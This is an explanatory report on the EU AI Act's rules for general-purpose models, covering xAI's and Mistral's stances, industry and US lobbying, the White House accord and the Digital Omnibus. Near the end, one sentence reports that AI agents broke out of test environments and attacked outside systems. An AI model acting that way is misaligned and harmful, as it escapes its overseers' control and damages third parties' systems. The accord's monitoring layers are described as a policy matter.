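xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025, the day after Google and two days before the duties took effect. In a post on X it wrote that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes its view of the rest. Other parts contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions were "clearly" an overreach. The company did not answer when Reuters asked whether it would sign the other two chapters, and in September 2026 the Commission still listed it for safety alone.

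xAI accepted the Safety and Security chapter, which has 32 measures and is where Meta's complaint about overreach is strongest. It rejected the Transparency and Copyright chapters, which have eight measures between them. The amount of work is therefore unlikely to have been xAI's main objection.

xAI more likely objected to rules about data. It named copyright explicitly, and it has also fought a disclosure law in California. Since 1 January 2026, that law, AB2013, has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the company's federal lawsuit, in which xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution. Sokhansanj calls the law "modest on its face".

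The trade-secret argument is weaker against the Code's Transparency chapter, because officials must keep the documentation they receive confidential. The EU rule that most resembles California's is the public training data summary, which the Act itself requires, so xAI could not avoid it by rejecting a chapter of the Code. Its post criticised "the AI Act and the Code" together, although only the Code is voluntary.

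xAI has to prove its compliance by other means for the two chapters it rejected, as Meta does for all three. On transparency, it must show that its documentation for the AI Office and for companies building on Grok is adequate. It could use the Code's model documentation form without signing, since the Commission offers the form for download, but outsiders cannot check whether it has.

There is more public evidence on copyright. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (July 2026), xAI wrote that it "respects opt-out signals" and gave one example, that it does not train on posts by X users who have opted out. That example covers users of Musk's own platform but gives a newspaper, or a photographer with a website, almost no information about how xAI handles their opt-outs.

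On 12 August, ten days after enforcement began, the company published a revised version for Grok 4.6, which it had developed from Grok 4.5. By then xAI had become part of Musk's SpaceX and changed its name to SpacexAI. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company again answered that it had not signed the Code's commitments on opt-outs. But it said that it respects websites' instructions not to train its models on their content, and that it uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets "as a signal" when deciding which sites to exclude.

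xAI was now describing conduct close to two commitments in the copyright chapter it had called an overreach, but differences that matter to rights holders remained. The Code's duty to exclude pirate sites follows European findings, whereas xAI relies on an American list and does not promise to exclude every site on it. The template does not ask about the chapter's other commitments, on infringing outputs and complaints, so the summary does not show what xAI does about them. The timing suggests that enforcement prompted the fuller answer, although xAI did not say so.

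xAI has been more consistent than Meta about safety. It signed the European safety chapter, agreed to federal testing in May 2026 while Meta was still holding out, and joined the White House accord, which Musk signed himself. Those are promises, and they do not show how carefully the company tests Grok.

The European Commission is also investigating Grok in a case unrelated to the Code. Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened the case against X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on X. That law covers how X handles the risks of illegal content and of the tools it offers, while Chapter V of the AI Act covers xAI's duties as the model's developer. The outcome of the case against X would therefore not show whether xAI's documentation or copyright policy is adequate.

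## Mistral AI and European industry: signing and asking for a delay

When Meta refused to sign the Code, Kaplan cited a letter in which European companies had asked the EU to postpone the AI Act. Mistral AI, the Paris company that many consider Europe's leading model developer, had signed that letter. By the time Kaplan cited it, Mistral had also committed to the Code. Two years earlier, it had campaigned to keep models like its own out of the Act.

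### The 2023 campaign

Three researchers founded Mistral in April 2023. On 14 June the European Parliament approved its list of duties for foundation models, and on 30 June more than 150 executives criticized the text in an open letter (Fortune, 2023). The signatories included the heads of Renault and Siemens, Mistral's founders, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

In the letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories warned that heavy rules for foundation models "regardless of their use cases" would drive companies abroad and scare off investors. They supported some regulation, and wrote that safety testing before release was among the requirements that "must be enforced". But they objected to fixing the details in law, and wanted the Act to state broad principles that an expert EU body would apply in a process that could change with the technology.

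The EU later did something similar when it left the detail of Article 55 to the independent experts who wrote the Code. The Act is milder than the letter on one point, because it requires safety testing only for models with systemic risk, a limit the executives had not asked for.

By the autumn Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, was arguing that the law should not regulate models. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he told a conference in October that a model was "almost … a programming language" and that the companies building applications had to make them safe. In a November statement reproduced by Willison (2023), he compared models to the programming language C, which is legal even though malware written in it is banned.

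Mensch is right that much of the harm depends on use, and a company that lets anyone download its model cannot supervise how people use it. But a C program does what its programmer wrote, whereas a company that builds on a language model inherits behaviour from training that it did not carry out and usually cannot inspect. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, also pointed out in *Protect the EU AI Act* that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their systems, which makes a model look more like a product than a programming language.

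Mistral had unusual access to officials for a company with 22 employees. Its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department within about two months of the company's founding, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, ran Mistral's relations with the EU and pushed the French government to oppose rules for foundation models, Social Europe reports. While in office, O had said that "we need more regulation". Corporate Europe Observatory says France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government.

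In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha met with ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company also argued for regulating applications rather than models.

### The three governments and the compromise

France, Germany and Italy adopted much of this argument in November 2023. Negotiators had already agreed on stricter controls for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. The three governments rejected that plan. In their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they wrote that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

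They proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do, where it fails and how the developer tested it. Codes of conduct would cover the rest.

The three governments opposed a stricter tier partly for commercial reasons. An earlier proposal would have bound only the major providers, mostly American. The Decoder reports that the governments feared smaller European providers would then lose trust, and therefore customers. The table compares the governments' paper with the final law.

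| Subject | The three governments, November 2023 | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for every model | A model card | Documentation, a copyright policy and a training data summary |
| Stricter rules for the most capable models | None | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Penalties | None at first, possible after an observation period | Fines, from a year after the duties began |
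| Codes | The main form of regulation | A voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties |

Parliament and the member states reached their deal on the night of 8 December. It set light rules for all models and stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. As far as outsiders knew, only GPT-4 and perhaps Gemini and one or two others had passed that threshold, according to Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). Two days after the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a much smaller model that matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many tests. *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* took the release as a sign that capable models would increasingly escape the stricter rules, and argued that even models trained with about 10^24 FLOP posed risks too serious for self-regulation.

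Mensch told the newspaper Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Jonas Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, said the text was fine.

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two start-ups' lobbying "tipped the scales". The start-ups did have access to policymakers, and the governments' arguments closely resemble theirs. But the governments did not get their way on either the stricter tier or the fines, and Mistral's main gain was a threshold high enough to exclude it from that tier. The light rules for other models might well have come anyway. A week before the deal, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, found that the Parliament, the Spanish presidency of the Council and the three governments already agreed on transparency.

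Mistral's independence also came into question. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models through its cloud. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies were negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The overlap does not prove that it had, since Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules and American companies were making the same case under their own names. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked lawmakers to drop the stricter tier.

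### The "stop the clock" letter

Mensch still sounded relaxed about the Act in early 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, reported in March that Mensch thought the law premature and too focused on technology, but was more worried about Europe's fragmented market and companies' slow adoption of AI.

Four months later he signed a letter asking the Commission to suspend the Act for two years. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) dates the letter to 3 July 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) reported that more than 45 organisations backed it. The list has since grown to 58 names on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business campaign led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. The signatories include Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML,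 Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa, BNP Paribas, TotalEnergies and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. ITPro named Google and Meta among the companies calling for the delay, but neither is on the list.

Twenty of the 58 people had also signed the 2023 letter. They include Mensch and Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who signed for his insurance company, Alan, and also sits on Mistral's board, according to Fortune (2025).

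The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU rules, but did not single out any article of the Act. They asked for a two-year pause covering two sets of duties:

- the rules for high-risk systems, then due in August 2026;
- the rules for general-purpose models, due a month after the letter, although the Code "has yet to be released".

The 2025 signatories wanted the EU to use the delay to finish its guidance and simplify the law. In 2023, executives had objected to regulating models regardless of their use. The 2025 signatories objected mainly to the timing, and they called for "simplified and practical regulation" rather than an exemption for models.

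IAPP reports that Poland and the Czech Republic had also raised the idea of a delay. But the Commission kept to its timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, and the EU later postponed only the rules on high-risk systems.

### Signing both

According to MLex, Mistral had agreed to sign the Code by 11 July, the day after it came out and eight days after the letter. Black Forest Labs also signed the letter and is on the Commission's list of Code signatories. Aleph Alpha signed the Code but neither of the two letters.

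Mistral's decision to sign both the letter and the Code of Practice is consistent. The letter asked lawmakers for a delay, and until they granted it Mistral still had to comply from 2 August. One complaint in the letter was that companies had no Code to work with, and the drafters had now supplied one. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offered signatories "streamlined compliance", which is worth more to a company with a small legal department than to Google.

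But Mistral's quick decision to sign weakens the case for a pause, at least for the rules on models. If Mistral had doubted that it could follow the rules, it would be unlikely to have committed to them within about a day. It probably knew the drafts well and joined the letter for broader reasons, mainly because it wanted EU digital law simplified, as it still does.

### Companies that build models and companies that use them

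Most of the companies behind the 2025 letter do not develop general-purpose models. They buy or license them, and the Act affects them differently than it affects Mistral.

The model rules are mostly a burden for Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, because all three are providers. The open-source exemption can spare Mistral some of the paperwork on models below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the company was still offering its newest model for download in October 2026 (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026). In 2023, probably no European company had a model that reached the threshold. Mistral now spends about €1 billion a year on research and development, so its largest models are likely to reach it if they have not already.

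Compliance may also benefit these developers. The three governments assumed in 2023 that customers trust a regulated supplier more. If they were right, signing should help Mistral, which earns about a fifth of its revenue from the public sector.

Langdock and Parloa, two German start-ups that signed the 2025 letter, have no duties of their own under Chapter V unless they retrain a model very heavily. Langdock sells a workplace assistant that runs on other developers' models, and Parloa sells AI agents for customer service. Article 53 gives both companies a right to information that they would otherwise have to negotiate for with OpenAI or Google from a weak position.

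Mensch's 2023 proposal would have left companies that deploy AI models worse off. Verfassungsblog argues that exempting models from the law shifts the regulatory burden to these companies, which would have had to answer for systems they did not build. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *A law for foundation models*, makes a related point about the original proposal for the Act. Product-safety law assumes that a product has an intended purpose, which a foundation model lacks, so the model itself would have fallen outside the Act.

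Companies that use models could still have reasons to want the model rules delayed. Suppliers may pass on their costs or release models later in Europe, and a strong European developer would give buyers more choice. But the pause they requested would have served them poorly. It would have moved the model rules to August 2027 and the high-risk rules for most uses to August 2028, leaving companies a year between the two to obtain documentation and prepare. Under the EU's actual timetable, suppliers' duties began 28 months before the high-risk rules apply.

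### Do the rules entrench American companies?

Mensch made this argument to a committee of French MPs in 2026. According to Paperjam, he said that "regulation favours the big players" because American platforms can absorb the legal and lobbying costs, while a start-up's fixed costs rise much faster. He also complained that the Act, the GDPR and rules on data and copyright cover similar subjects but each require different documents.

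Compliance does weigh more heavily on small companies, because a company has to write a copyright policy whether it has ten customers or ten million. Mensch said Mistral had five people working on compliance, which was manageable for a company of about 1,000 employees. In 2023, the same team would have been almost a quarter of its staff. But the five handle other laws as well as the AI Act, and a young company whose models stay below the threshold has far fewer duties.

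The strictest duties also fall on the largest developers, including those outside the EU, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) notes. Google's request in 2023 to drop the stricter tier is further evidence against the argument, since Google would have had less reason to fight rules that protected it. This isn't conclusive, because a company can oppose rules that burden it even if they burden its rivals more.

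The history of Mistral's rivals suggests that other problems matter more than the Act's rules. Fortune reported that by January 2025, well-funded start-ups in Germany and the UK had faltered or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral as Europe's main contender. The duties for models had not yet begun, and the UK is not in the EU. Fear of the coming rules might have deterred some investors, as the 2023 letter predicted, but Mistral still attracted them. *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (24matins, 2026) reports that the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine.

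Mistral can also lose customers on price and quality. DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează* reports that the German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones, which Ecosia's chief executive said halved costs and improved overall performance. The same article quotes Mensch as saying that Europe has a "balance sheet" problem, meaning that it lacks the capital and computing power to train advanced models. He told the MPs that one gigawatt of AI capacity, Mistral's target for 2029, costs about $50 billion over five years. The salaries of five compliance staff are negligible by comparison.

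The Act therefore probably explains little of American companies' lead. It is more likely to hurt a start-up that wants to train large models but is too small to have a compliance department, roughly as Mistral was in 2023.

### Where Mistral stands in 2026

Mistral now campaigns more against Europe's dependence on foreign models than against the Act. In September 2026, EU leaders favoured building applications on foreign models over trying to match the most advanced ones. Mensch called this approach a trap. He warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). The head of DeepL, a German translation company, agreed that Europe needs its own models.

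In a column for Le Monde, Mensch cited the two weeks in June when Anthropic's Fable and Mythos went offline, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. The example is a good one because the AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model but does not oblige a foreign company to keep supplying one. The argument for European models also serves Mistral's interests, and a European model that no foreign government can switch off is not necessarily better in other ways. The Next Web cites an Estonian study in which Mistral's top model ranked about 47th of 60 at filtering out Russian disinformation.

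The French government supports Mistral and holds an indirect stake in it. In November, with a presidential election due in the spring, Mensch denied that the company was President Macron's "personal project" and said that support for AI crossed party lines (eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026)).

In its policy playbook, Mistral AI asks for adjustments to the Act rather than its repeal. The company wants clearer documentation requirements, defined thresholds for systemic risk, and access for model developers to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It also wants the EU to apply new rules only once the relevant standards and guidelines exist, which would turn the main complaint of the 2025 letter into a general principle.

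Mistral goes further on copyright, proposing that all commercial providers pay a levy on their revenue to fund new content and Europe's cultural sectors. In return, they would not be liable for training on anything accessible on the web. Because the levy would rise with revenue, Google and OpenAI would pay far more than Mistral, which avoids the problem of fixed costs. But the proposal would also greatly weaken the opt-outs that Mistral promised to respect when it signed the Copyright chapter, and publishers who do not want their work used at all would lose the most.

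Mistral even wants to add to the documentation that Article 53 of the Act requires. Under its playbook, AI providers with annual revenue above €500 million would have to include their systems' energy, water and resource use or lose access to public contracts. Mistral expected revenue of €1 billion in 2026, so the rule would cover it. The calculation would use the actual local energy mix, which would favour companies that run their data centres on France's largely nuclear electricity.

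## Trade associations and the US government: pressure on the rules

Google and Amazon signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Later that year CCIA Europe, a trade association to which both belong, told the Commission that the "first priority" should be to delay the AI Act. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, quotes the demand. Mistral had also signed the Code and asked for a delay, but under its own name. When an association makes the request, its members don't have to make it publicly themselves, and outsiders cannot tell which of them wanted what. The US government also openly called for weaker rules.

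### What the associations objected to

The drafters published their third draft in March 2025. *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, who said the draft made "limited progress". He objected to copyright and transparency duties that he thought would threaten trade secrets, and to "burdensome external risk assessments". DOT Europe, whose members also include large American technology companies, found the draft somewhat improved. Its main complaint was that the draft still required third-party risk assessment, although the Act does not.

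National and start-up associations were milder. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations called the draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" in an open letter. Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI* asked for legal clarity for companies that modify models. The Commission's guidelines largely settled that point in July.

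CCIA Europe was harsher about the final Code. On 10 July, the day the Code came out, it said the copyright section "has worsened", citing complaint procedures for rights holders, requirements for search engines and a vague process for developing new opt-out signals. It also said that signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". Google and Amazon signed within three weeks, so they evidently did not find the disadvantage decisive. CCIA Europe's complaint about timing was stronger, because the Commission still had not published its guidelines on which models the rules covered, 23 days before the rules took effect.

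Bitkom, Germany's digital association, responded the same day with *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025). The association found the Code simpler than the early drafts and closer to the Act. It liked that the safety rules now focused on results and left the methods to companies, but disliked the paperwork for rights holders' complaints and the duty to keep searching for any risk a model might conceivably cause. It was happier than CCIA Europe with the copyright rules, because the final text generally did not hold providers responsible for datasets that others had compiled.

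### Access to the drafters

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on lobbying papers and interviews with participants. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations to the drafting process, but only model providers got workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Nearly half of those on the reported invitation list were American companies. The fifteen included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

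The other 350 or so organisations attended larger meetings. They had to send in questions beforehand and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from the rights group Article 19 said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

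Google had complained to the Commission in January that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but a workshop with the drafters gives more influence than one vote among hundreds on which questions the drafters will answer.

The Commission had a reason to meet providers separately, since they would have to carry out the measures and knew best how their models worked. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Everyone could also comment in writing. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counts 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. But preparing a submission took staff and expertise. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice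 has its critics* (2025) notes that even some who praised the process's openness found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier.

In late June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting drew to a close.

Corporate Europe Observatory also questioned the role of the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and CEPS's paying members included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. According to people involved, the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising comments gives some influence over what drafters notice, but the investigation found no example of a slanted summary. Christoph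 Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. In June the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman, who examines complaints about EU institutions (Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025)).

Companies also had leverage that other participants lacked, because a voluntary code is useless if nobody signs it. Kroet reports that in February 2025, five months before the final text, Kaplan said Meta would not sign. Google cast doubt on its participation at about the same time. A civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters would concede enough to get them. Drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process.

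Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers lobbying on every digital law, including those on privacy and competition, so it gives little indication of how much was spent on the Code.

### What changed between the drafts

The table follows four disputed provisions through the last three versions of the Code.

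| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Check them for copyright compliance | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | Providers generally not responsible |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit infringing uses of the model | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards |
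| Outside evaluation before release | Compulsory | Compulsory unless the model is sufficiently safe | Compulsory unless the model is similarly safe to another or the company cannot find evaluators |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the compulsory list of risks | Optional | Not one of the four specified risks, but companies must also look for others |

Companies got more of what they wanted on copyright than on other issues. Google and Microsoft had argued that checking datasets would "reverse the burden of proof", and Google had asked for a standard of "reasonable efforts". The third draft adopted that wording in several places. It had six copyright measures, and the final Code has five. In March, publishers already thought the drafters had conceded too much to the companies. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands, told Kroet that the law requires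 AI companies to actually achieve lawful access, so it was "not good enough" to ask for their best efforts.

Companies mostly lost on outside evaluation, which the think tank interface called arguably the most contentious measure of the process. The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", The Decoder reported, and the requirement survived every later round. Companies kept some control, since they appoint the evaluators and can skip them in the two cases in the table. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the third draft made it harder for providers to excuse themselves from outside assessment, even though it thought that draft considerably diluted.

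The fight over the list of risks was the most political. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters to make assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination optional, and the third draft did so. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies had used identical wording and concluded that they had coordinated. They probably had, but without much secrecy, since Google's joint paper was openly written on behalf of several providers.

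Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary" (Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act itself gives harmful bias and loss of privacy as examples of such risks. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) added that outside evaluators would examine only the risks the provider had identified, so a shorter list of risks would also weaken the independent checks.

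The final Code gave the critics part of what they wanted. Its four specified risks leave out discrimination, but companies must also consider risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. Bitkom disliked this open-ended search, saying that the duty had become stricter and that there were hardly any established methods for assessing many of these risks.

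Google also objected to the second draft's key performance indicators, which it said would distract from safety, and the third draft dropped them.

None of these matches proves that lobbying caused a change. The drafters had a legal reason to move discrimination, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and small models can discriminate too. They may also have found some of the industry's arguments convincing. Some company requests failed, such as Microsoft's on harmful manipulation. The chairs wrote in their statement on the final safety chapter, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that drafting had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". Lobbying is most likely to have mattered on copyright, where the text moved steadily towards the companies' position and the drafters knew that a strict chapter might deter companies from signing.

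### Objections from Washington

The Trump administration attacked EU technology law before it turned to the Code. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that regulation could "kill" AI. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the administration also threatened tariffs that month on governments that taxed or fined large American technology companies.

In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reports that the letter opposed adopting the Code in its current form. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, adds that the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and sought a pause in implementing the Act. Writing to the governments made sense because the AI Board, which represents them, had to assess the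 Code. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter, according to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025).

A week later the Commission missed its 2 May deadline for the final text. An official told Kroet that participants had asked for more time to comment. The letter was probably not the main cause of the delay, since the third draft had come out late and Euronews had reported in March that the final version would appear in May at the earliest.

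The US government did not stop the Code. When the Commission and the AI Board endorsed it on 1 August, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta had refused two weeks earlier and xAI had signed only one chapter, and neither faced a penalty for that. But the Commission made refusal less attractive by raising the prospect of closer scrutiny.

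The tariff threat may matter more now than it did then. It concerned fines, which the Commission can now impose on model providers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, eight weeks after the EU's enforcement powers began, the US government got its own commitments from AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* sets out its four layers:

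- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- independent outside auditors or evaluators;
- an independent board committee that reviews the reports of the auditors and the internal team.

The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord leaves open whether the government will turn some of these measures into law.

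| | White House accord | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding duties, with a voluntary Code on how to meet them |
| Outside checks | Auditors or evaluators working with the company | Evaluators appointed by the company under the Code, and evaluations by the Commission |
| Who gets the results | The company's board committee | The AI Office |
| Named harms | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
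| Copyright and training data | Not among the four layers | A copyright policy and a public summary |
| Penalty | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The safety measures overlap a good deal. The main difference is that an American auditor who finds a serious problem reports it to the company, while the AI Office can demand changes or a recall.

The signatories described the accord in modest terms. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies assessing only their own work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

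The day before the meeting, OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests. The decision is not clear evidence for either self-restraint or regulation, because OpenAI had also signed the Code, which forbids releasing a model whose risks the company finds unacceptable. Even with a voluntary accord, the US government has power over models. Three months earlier, it had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable and Mythos.

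The Commission wants a binding agreement that includes the United States, but has so far failed to persuade Trump. It renewed the effort after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

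The main success of the campaign for delay was the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. It applied from 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk uses would have taken effect.

The regulation delays those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as recruitment, education and border control. AI safety components in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the official reason is to allow time for the harmonised standards that companies need in order to comply.

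The dates for general-purpose models did not change. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirmed on 3 August that the Omnibus had not affected the AI Office's new powers over model providers.

In their submissions, companies and associations had asked for delays of quite different sizes:

- Meta wanted the EU to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act while it carried out reforms.
- CCIA Europe wanted a delay until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes or standards were available.
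- DigitalEurope, which counts the largest American technology companies among its members, asked for a delay to the high-risk rules until at least 12 months after the standards came out.

DigitalEurope came closest to getting what it asked for, but the EU set fixed dates, so companies will not automatically get more time if the standards are late again.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposal with lobbying papers and found many similarities. Google, for example, wanted permission to process sensitive personal data to detect bias in all AI systems, which the Act had allowed only for high-risk ones. The final Omnibus extends this permission to other systems where strictly necessary. The Parliament and the Council later made the proposal less generous to companies in places. The Commission had suggested giving existing generative systems until February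 2027 to mark their output, but lawmakers settled on December 2026. The proposal would also have let companies stop registering systems they had judged not to be high-risk, as DigitalEurope and DOT Europe wanted. Mayer Brown's July 2026 summary still lists the registration duty, so it appears to have survived.

The Omnibus gave large developers more time, but it also contains provisions that nobody in the industry campaign had asked for. It bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also strengthens the AI Office, which becomes the sole supervisor of many AI systems built on general-purpose models and of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026).

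### Why the model rules kept their dates

The same associations and the same foreign government pressed for both delays, so pressure alone cannot explain why only one succeeded.

The most convincing difference is that the guidance for models was ready. The Code and the Commission's guidelines had been available since July 2025, whereas companies could truthfully say that the standards for high-risk systems did not exist. By CCIA Europe's own formula, a 12-month delay from that date would have ended in July 2026, a month before fines became possible. The association could still complain that the duties had started too early, but not that enforcement had.

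It also mattered that the model rules had already applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Most of the large providers had signed a code promising to follow them, so a delay would have suspended obligations that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had publicly accepted. The high-risk rules had not started, so postponing them did not suspend any duties already in force. Providers also already had extra time to bring their older models into compliance.

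Delaying the high-risk rules would have helped European banks, manufacturers and employers, many of which had signed or sympathised with the "stop the clock" letter. Delaying the strictest model rules would have helped a handful of mostly American developers. A European government could defend a delay to the high-risk rules as help for its own economy, but a delay to the model rules would have looked like a concession to Washington. The American campaign may therefore have made that delay less likely, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

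Events in 2026 probably ruled out any late change. Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, showed how good models had become at finding security flaws, and AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. These incidents came after the Commission's proposal, so they cannot explain why it left the model rules alone. But Mythos, at least, helps explain why the Parliament and the Council had little reason to add a delay before the final vote.

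## What companies have published under the rules

Providers have had to publish a training data summary for each new model since 2 August 2025, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules but not its model rules. This is the easiest duty to check from outside, since anyone can compare a company's answers with the questions on the form it fills in. The largest developers published no summaries for most of the first year. Most of them now have, but a newspaper or an artist can rarely tell from the answers whether a company trained on their work.

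### The Commission's template

The AI Office released the form on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission. It has six pages and three parts, which Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe as follows:

- general information about the provider and the model, including the kinds and amount of training data;
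- the sources of the data, meaning public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic (AI-generated) data and anything else;
- how the company processed the data, in particular how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

A company must post the summary of its training data on its website and on every public channel through which it distributes the model, no later than the day of release, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. The template requires less detail about licensed data than about other sources.

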